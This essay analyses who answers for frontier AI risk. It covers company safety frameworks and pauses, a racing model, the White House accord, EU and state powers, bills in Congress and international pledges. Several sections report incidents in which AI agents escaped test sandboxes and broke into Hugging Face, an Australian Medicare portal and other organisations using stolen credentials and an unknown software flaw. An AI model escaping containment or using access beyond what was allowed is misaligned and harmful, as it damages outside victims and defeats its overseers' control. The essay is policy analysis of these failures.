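OpenAI's leaders also want shared rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was doing. They think society should set the limits, but they don't say who would enforce them.

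A company that asks for a law still has to decide what to do before it passes. It can slow down voluntarily, just as a driver who thinks the speed limit is too high can. The companies reply that if they slow down alone, somebody less careful will overtake them.

### The excuse from competition

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when two companies in this position would stop.

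In the model, both companies improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a company that has stopped can't start again. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Any advance in the leading technology may cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk comes only from development, so if both stop, they can safely keep selling what they have already built.

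Suppose one company has stopped. The other keeps going as long as

growth rate of its profit from further progress > λ,

where λ is the risk of disaster per year at its present level of technology.

Competition makes progress more profitable for each company, so companies accept more risk before they stop. In one of the paper's illustrations, progress increases a company's profit at a rate of 30 per cent a year because its product is better, and by another 50 per cent because it takes customers from an equally advanced rival. The risk of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at a rate of 40 per cent a year. The companies would stop once the risk reached 30 per cent a year if progress didn't affect how they split the market, but because it does, they continue until the risk reaches 80 per cent. On these invented numbers, competing for customers raises the total chance of disaster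 before they stop from about 22 per cent to about 78 per cent.

But Fudenberg and Koh's main result is that the companies do stop if each can see at once when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. They go at least as far as one would if its rival had never started, and no further than one would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. At that upper limit, a company that stops knows its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too, so neither gains by continuing.

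The result changes if news travels slowly, because a company that stops then loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and the rival may still cause the disaster. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They always race forever if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

When the companies trust each other only moderately, faster news of whether the other has stopped can do harm, because each may wait to see the other stop and neither stops first. Once news travels fast enough, stopping early becomes possible again.

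The model has only two companies, and both know how large the risk is. Each counts only its own lost profits and ignores the deaths of everyone else, so even a company with no serious rival would go further than the rest of us should want.

*Racing to Ruin* supports part of the companies' excuse, because in its model rational companies that would all like to stop can fail to do so. But when the risk is small compared with the profits, each company would keep going even if its rival stopped, so competition is no excuse.

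The excuse also depends on how easily the companies can see what their rivals are doing, which the companies can change. OpenAI says it must make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. To help create a common measure of progress, it published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But according to InfoCom, the scores come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

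Anthropic has held back a model on its own before. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release for more safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

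A company that holds back alone may soon fall further behind its rivals than it would today. 80,000 Hours points out that if a rival had fully automated its research, a one-month pause might put a company several months behind. That is a good reason to arrange a joint slowdown before any company reaches that point.

### Safety rules and their exceptions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company cite competition as a reason to lower the safeguards it requires. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. 80,000 Hours summarizes the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which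 leaves out these conditions.

OpenAI's reason for allowing lower safeguards is that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. That makes sense for misuse. If a terrorist can get help with a virus from someone else's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because OpenAI's model is no safer when a rival's model escapes. The condition about overall risk should rule out lowering safeguards in that case, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the condition is met. Its internal safety advisers can only make recommendations, though the board can reverse leadership's decision.

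The duty to keep stronger safeguards than a rival also protects the public very little when the rival is reckless. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard meets the duty. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic made a firmer promise and then withdrew it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, which required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without that requirement.

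In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old thresholds had proved too ambiguous. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to show that the models were safe, but the results didn't prove them dangerous either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger grew, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the strictest standards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

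Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on its models' risks, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

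Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise them, particularly if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. Those who joined or praised the company because they thought so have some reason to feel misled.

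Anthropic's reasons vary in strength. A promise that can't be kept doesn't protect anyone, and Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so instead of quietly defining the strictest standards to be easy to meet. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous should be more careful, as Anthropic says it was. Competition is the weakest reason. Pausing is easy when everyone else has stopped, so a promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead.

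Tech Trenches mentions Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of them never will. The criticism is fair. In the example of five companies, any three could prevent the disaster by stopping, but if each company insists that all five must stop, none has to stop when one refuses. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause if enough of its rivals did.

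### Pauses and delays

The companies' written rules have been a poor guide to what they do. Anthropic delayed its next model in the autumn even though it had dropped its duty to pause in February, and OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work despite keeping its exception for competition.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had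 already halted any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. This was a real sacrifice, though a fairly short-lived one, since GPT-6.2 Astra was among the newest models by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases.

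Much of this restraint followed OpenAI's failures, so the company deserves some credit for it, but less than if it had acted before anything went wrong. OpenAI's framework also required it to halt development of any model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Once it suspected that Astra had such abilities, continuing as before would have been hard to reconcile with that rule.

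Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week delay, which makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint. It made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research.

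Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a six-week delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. The figure of two or three days also doesn't account for the delay's main purpose, which is to improve the next model's security and alignment.

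Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check any of this. The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. But Anthropic had already told investors in a 26 October filing that it had delayed the training by more than a month, and lying in such a filing is legally risky, so the blogger believes Anthropic did move something.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a stop that rivals can't see gives them no reason to stop too. Anthropic could get more from its next pause by letting outsiders confirm the dates. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company and are supposed to have roughly an employee's access. Zvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators quite that much access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

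### Whether the warnings are self-serving

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals also had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam made a version of the same charge, complaining that the leading companies would write the rules and then shut everyone else out.

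Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagrees with Sacks and, after years of listening to corporate spin, thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say. He quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks this makes matters worse. If the people most worried about AI are building it, Shapira argues, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

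Anthropic does have something to gain. It has a large legal team, a reputation for safety to sell and, since November, shareholders to please.

Amodei's proposals are better evidence of his motives than anyone's guess. He wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted a law for its own protection would instead ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei's terms would cost Anthropic money, but they don't rule out self-interest, because the law could still hurt smaller rivals more unless a high threshold exempted them.

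Since Sacks has now told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, he can hardly maintain that the danger is only a sales pitch.

### Who answers for the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI set up the July test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, including the test's weakened safeguards and indirect route to the internet. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems using stolen passwords or other credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

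OpenAI could have foreseen, without predicting this particular attack, that a model chosen for its hacking ability might find a way out of its test. In its 2025 framework, published 15 months before the break-in, OpenAI considered models that could get past sandboxing, the isolation meant to keep a test away from everything else. It warned that such models could weaken its ability to control every other risk.

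OpenAI was justified in weakening the model's safeguards, because a developer can't learn how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, and the public needs somebody to find out. But that didn't justify leaving the model a way out of the test environment. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, and by November it had taken whole computer clusters offline. The change was expensive, but OpenAI managed it within four months, so it probably had a reasonable alternative before the test too.

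Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety assumptions were not strong enough. OpenAI is responsible for the break-in by the usual conditions for blame, since it caused the harm, could have known of the danger, and could have acted differently. A security flaw at Hugging Face helped the agents get in, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI.

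Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A company that tests hacking agents should not have to rely on its victims to raise the alarm. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. If the alert is serious and its teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the activity. Thompson recommends specific duties like these, though he would also want to know which person is in charge of them.

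Other companies' failures make OpenAI's look less exceptional. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar break-in on 5 August. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google knew at the time, it could have warned OpenAI two months before the July test, and it would share some responsibility for what happened to Hugging Face even though its own model was not involved.

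The harm fell mainly on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test. Nobody died and the company is still operating, so the harm was small by the standards of this debate. But like the residents downstream on the island, Hugging Face bore a risk that someone else had chosen for it.

Accountability means having to explain your conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. OpenAI has explained a good deal. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the controls OpenAI introduced afterwards, and OpenAI also lost time and money through its pauses. But OpenAI chose those consequences. Hugging Face said it would not sue for now, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, and LawAI doubts that OpenAI even had to report the break-in to a state. OpenAI has behaved fairly responsibly since July, but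 no one clearly had the power to make it do so.

### What employees can do

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which is strong evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few executives. But signing does not commit them to do anything at work, where they have the most influence.

OpenAI's researchers helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September by raising concerns from inside the company. Jacob Coxon instead resigned from Anthropic. This let him warn the public as someone who had seen the race from inside, but he lost his chance to object to the next release.

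OpenAI and Anthropic both have formal routes for dissent. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of its test results. Anthropic has expanded its reporting channels and lets staff make informal inquiries about possible breaches of its policy. These routes help when managers want to hear bad news, but otherwise an employee needs someone outside the company to tell and a law that protects her for doing so.

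Job applicants also have influence, if Amodei is right that companies listen closely to people who turn down their offers. A sought-after researcher could ask for a specific commitment, such as publicly disclosing every break-in within a week, before she accepts an offer.

### What liability adds

Civil liability could make AI companies answer to someone other than themselves. It weakens the excuse that competition forces them to skip precautions, because a rival that skips them may also have to pay damages later. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, and a victim's lawyer would look for documents like OpenAI's 2025 warning about sandboxing.

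Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, so that a company pays when it fails to take reasonable care. A fault rule encourages a company to run each test carefully, but gives it little reason to run fewer dangerous tests, because the company pays nothing for accidents that happen despite careful testing. Strict liability would make the company pay for those accidents too, but it would also discourage some useful tests, including ones that reveal problems before the public finds them.

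Neither rule works well when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion, the company responsible could pay at most $100 billion, and a $2 billion precaution would make the disaster 1 percentage point less likely. The precaution saves society $5 billion on average but saves the company only $1 billion, so a company that cares only about money won't take it.

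Amodei accepts that liability can't ensure safety by itself and wants regulation as well, and Zvi agrees. Sacks, who would rather rely on liability than on an approval regime, needs to explain how it would handle disasters whose damages no company could pay, and smaller cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where a victim with a plausible claim has so far chosen not to sue.

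## What governments and international bodies answer for

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI largely decided for itself what to explain and what consequences it would face. A government can change that by demanding answers and penalising bad ones. But governments also make mistakes, including failing to act, so someone has to be able to judge them too.

### Bovens's test

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) uses "accountability" only where an actor, such as a company or a minister, must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, and may face consequences after the forum has questioned and judged it. Because nobody is against accountability, politicians use the word more loosely, for almost anything good.

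A company that voluntarily publishes a blog post about an accident isn't accountable in this sense, because it could leave out whatever it liked and nobody could question it. Publishing a safety plan isn't enough either. Transparency gives a forum information, but Bovens points out that it doesn't ensure anyone in particular will examine that information.

The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against officials, cannot punish anyone, but they often get people redress because bad publicity hurts or a parliament acts on their findings. The consequences also only have to be possible, so a minister whose answers parliament praises has still been accountable to it.

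Accountability of this kind comes mostly after the event, which is too late for the losses in premise 1. If AI kills everyone or leaves people permanently powerless, no forum will be left to judge whoever was at fault. For such losses, a forum has to judge precautions in advance and penalise carelessness that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

Bovens's test gives these results for the institutions with the most say over frontier AI:

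| | What it answers for | Who can judge it | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Whether the company controls its models | Shareholders and courts | Directors can lose their seats or a lawsuit |
| Outside auditors | Whether their findings are honest and competent | Mainly the companies that hire them | Losing the contract, and sometimes a lawsuit |
| The US president | His orders and how agencies carry them out | Courts, Congress and voters | Courts can block his orders, Congress can impeach him and voters can punish his party |
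| Congress | The laws it passes or fails to pass | Voters, and courts for the laws it passes | Members can lose their seats, and courts can strike down a law |
| The states | Their own laws and lawsuits | Their voters, courts and Congress | Officials can lose office, and Congress or a court can override a law |
| The European Commission | How it enforces the AI Act | The European Parliament and the EU's Court of Justice | Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, and the court can annul its decisions |
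| The UN | Its reports and recommendations | Its member states | Less money and cooperation |

Some of these forums have the wrong incentives. Shareholders judge a board mainly by the value of their shares, and at Meta the other shareholders can't remove Mark Zuckerberg because he controls most of the votes. An auditor has the most to fear from the company it examines. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

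Congress is especially hard to hold to account for inaction. Courts can strike down an AI law but can't order Congress to pass one. Only voters can punish Congress for doing nothing, and each has a single vote to judge its record on AI, taxes and everything else.

### What the White House Accord asks

The accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September fits on one page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and make sure they don't hack anyone. An internal team and an outside auditor should both check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

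These are sensible measures. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, James Görgen (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring during tests, months before the Hugging Face break-in. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If a board committee had been receiving independent reports on the tests, the warning might have reached someone under less pressure to meet that schedule.

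But companies don't have to share the reports with anyone outside the company. Görgen notes that the reports don't go to any public authority, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies needn't publish their audit results. The companies also have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

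It is unclear what would happen if a company broke the accord. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" but didn't name any. By law, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States must make its agreements with companies verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of that committee proposes striking out the accord's statement that "we believe each company should" adopt the controls, because nobody can prove that a company has broken it.

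The official found the word "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI.

The best defence of the accord comes from the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Cato argues that the accord can adapt as AI changes, and that companies can choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them. After an accident, the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. Cato also thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish a company that breaks a public promise.

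The FTC would have some basis to act, since the companies also declared that they "are committed to doing this". But they promised only "robust" controls, and critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* say they left that term undefined, so a company could defend almost any control as robust. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC is already investigating how AI companies disclose incidents and contain their agents, and that it plans to compel executives to testify. That would be real accountability, but it comes from consumer protection law and would be possible without the accord.

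President Trump is accountable for how his administration reviews advanced AI models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that his June order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to these models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked him in September to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. If the framework is secret, the public can't tell whether officials are looking for the right dangers or treating some companies better than others.

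### The Medicare break-in

On 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August, but it didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It did so by emailing an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

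OpenAI had to explain its delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to warn people with only partial information. He agreed that the government might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

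Kwon's explanation accounts for the weeks before the email better than for what followed. Görgen reports that OpenAI published a list of incidents days after writing to Services Australia and left this one out. OpenAI may have done so because Australian officials were anxious that it would announce the break-in before they were ready. But the public didn't learn of the break-in until the prime minister revealed it in late September.

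The government's delays also needed explaining. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Services Australia had already been slow to handle earlier problems. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the national audit office found it processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. That figure concerns personal information, which the agent apparently never reached, but it suggests that the slow response in September was not unusual.

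The Australian government would find it harder to explain why the country still had no AI law. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that a Senate committee recommended one after an eight-month inquiry in 2024 and complained that large technology companies had avoided its questions. The government now expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

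By Bovens's test, OpenAI gave an explanation, answered questions and heard a judgement. The consequences so far have been bad publicity and a government review of whether the hack broke Australian law. OpenAI's duty to explain was weaker, because an Australian committee has little power over an executive in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear. Australian ministers, by contrast, must answer to parliament and can lose the next election. Australians could therefore hold their own government to account for reacting slowly more easily than OpenAI for the break-in.

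Mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering and OpenAI says it would welcome, would help correct this. If the law set a deadline of, say, three days and a large fine for missing it, OpenAI could not have spent a month deciding whether it knew enough.

### Europe's powers and the states'

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over frontier developers. Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed it to test general-purpose models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

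However, the Act mostly excludes research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could punish an American company whose unreleased model escaped from a test. Even where the Act applies, fines will deter companies only if they believe the Commission is willing to impose them. Chatham House describes a shift in the EU from safety towards competitiveness, partly because Europeans fear American retaliation.

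American states have weaker sanctions. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency law, which is trivial for a company as rich as Anthropic. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois also requires safety audits and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Officials should learn more from Illinois's audits than from a company's own safety plan, if the auditors are independent.

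Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which the White House opposed, in the coming session. He told a panel on 1 December that Utah legislators were considering mandatory audits but worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both are right. A state could address Fiefia's worry by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the audit, but the auditor would still need a standard to judge the company against.

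### What the next Congress can do

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republicans to pass one. If Trump vetoes it, they will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. If a strict law failed for lack of those votes, Democrats could fairly blame others.

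They would have no such excuse for failing to investigate, because hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature. Their main obstacle may be rivalry among themselves. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. This could be another case of the problem of many hands, because if half a dozen committees each oversee a part of AI, each can assume that a danger is another's responsibility.

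The bill with the best-developed support is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

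That would give the federal government the power to stop a dangerous training run, which it now lacks. But the word "imminent" could make the power hard to use in time. Officials may learn only gradually that a model is dangerous, and a court might reject an emergency order that relied on the kind of ambiguous tests that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could still set stricter rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

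A floor would not give companies the uniform rules that Schruers wants, since they might still have to comply with stricter laws that vary by state. But it would let states correct a federal law that proved too weak. On 1 December, Fiefia argued against a federal proposal to displace state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would go much further. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Existing models have already done the first two. If a model had to meet only one criterion, the ban could cover products that companies sell today, but if it had to meet all of them, a company might escape the ban by removing one of the abilities.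 The sponsors would need to settle how many criteria a model must meet before anyone could judge the bill's downsides.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored that ban, reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised models or disable technical safeguards. Dennis Thompson would probably approve of the focus on individuals. But the bill should exempt properly sealed tests, because some of them require weaker safeguards.

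None of this is likely to become law soon. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, but at the panel on 1 December he did not expect a comprehensive bill to become law within a year. Fiefia wasn't confident either, and Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Trump has asked a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force for a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around the beginning of February.

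### Voters' share

Voters judge both Congress and the president's party, and many considered AI when they voted in the midterm elections on 3 November. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll with a similar result and write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

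The purpose of the mandate is less clear. The poll's wording combines AI with data centres, so the 56 per cent could include people angry about their electricity bills, people afraid of superintelligence and people who want more data centres. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that much of the concern was local. The poll strongly suggests that people want politicians to pay attention to AI, but it is weak evidence that they support any particular bill.

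On Young's account, each voter has a small share of the responsibility for making AI safer. Voters aren't accountable in Bovens's sense, because ballots are secret and nobody can make voters explain their votes. They shouldn't be, since a government that could question people about their votes could also punish them. But voters can still deserve blame. If most of them really thought about AI this time, they will find it harder to claim after a disaster that they had never considered it.

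How much blame voters deserve depends partly on what they could find out. A voter can look up how her senator voted on an AI testing bill, but she may never learn that a committee chair kept another bill from coming to a vote. If legislators want to share responsibility with the public, they have to vote openly and disclose who blocked each bill.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Australians can't vote in American elections, but the United States has some duties towards them under international law. In 1941 a tribunal ruled on a Canadian smelter whose fumes had drifted across the border and damaged farms in Washington State. It held that a country may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Eight years later, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible when mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed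 44 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships.

Such cases led to a general duty of due diligence. A government must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to other countries from activities under its control, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers harm done through computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that countries should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but they called this a voluntary norm.

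Even if the duty applies to AI, the United States probably didn't breach it in June. There is no sign that its government knew about the Medicare break-in beforehand, and the damage was small. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all now acknowledged that their models broke into other organisations' systems. If an American model later shuts down a foreign hospital network and the US government has still required no precautions, it will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

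Even if the duty exists, the injured country might have no forum in which to make that case, and Bovens's test requires one. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both countries accept its authority, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

### Talks and pledges

The UN gives every country a chance to ask questions. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July, accompanied by a new scientific panel's preliminary report. Chesterman and Hall, who both helped advise the UN on AI, value the dialogue because groups of powerful states or companies don't include every country. But the UN can't impose consequences on a company or overrule a powerful government. Chatham House adds that the UN's search for consensus may limit agreements to what the most reluctant member will accept.

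In September the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for discussing incidents. The talks don't let either country punish the other, but they could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident, not an attack. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. If each country makes its own AI safer because that is in its interest, neither has to trust the other very much.

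In November ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined Canada, France and four other countries in signing a "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

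The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, followed a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic have now joined three public pledges in under ten weeks. Journalists and rivals can use the pledges to embarrass the two companies, but one court with the power to fine them would probably have more effect.

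### An international agency

Chesterman and Hall want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments learn to regulate. It would not license every model. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could start it with willing companies and scientists, so that the United States and China couldn't delay it.

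Such an agency would be more like an ombudsman than a court. It could investigate what went wrong and publish its findings, but others would have to impose the consequences. That could still work well. If the agency reported that a company had hidden a break-in, the European Commission might fine the company, and the Australian government might stop buying its products.

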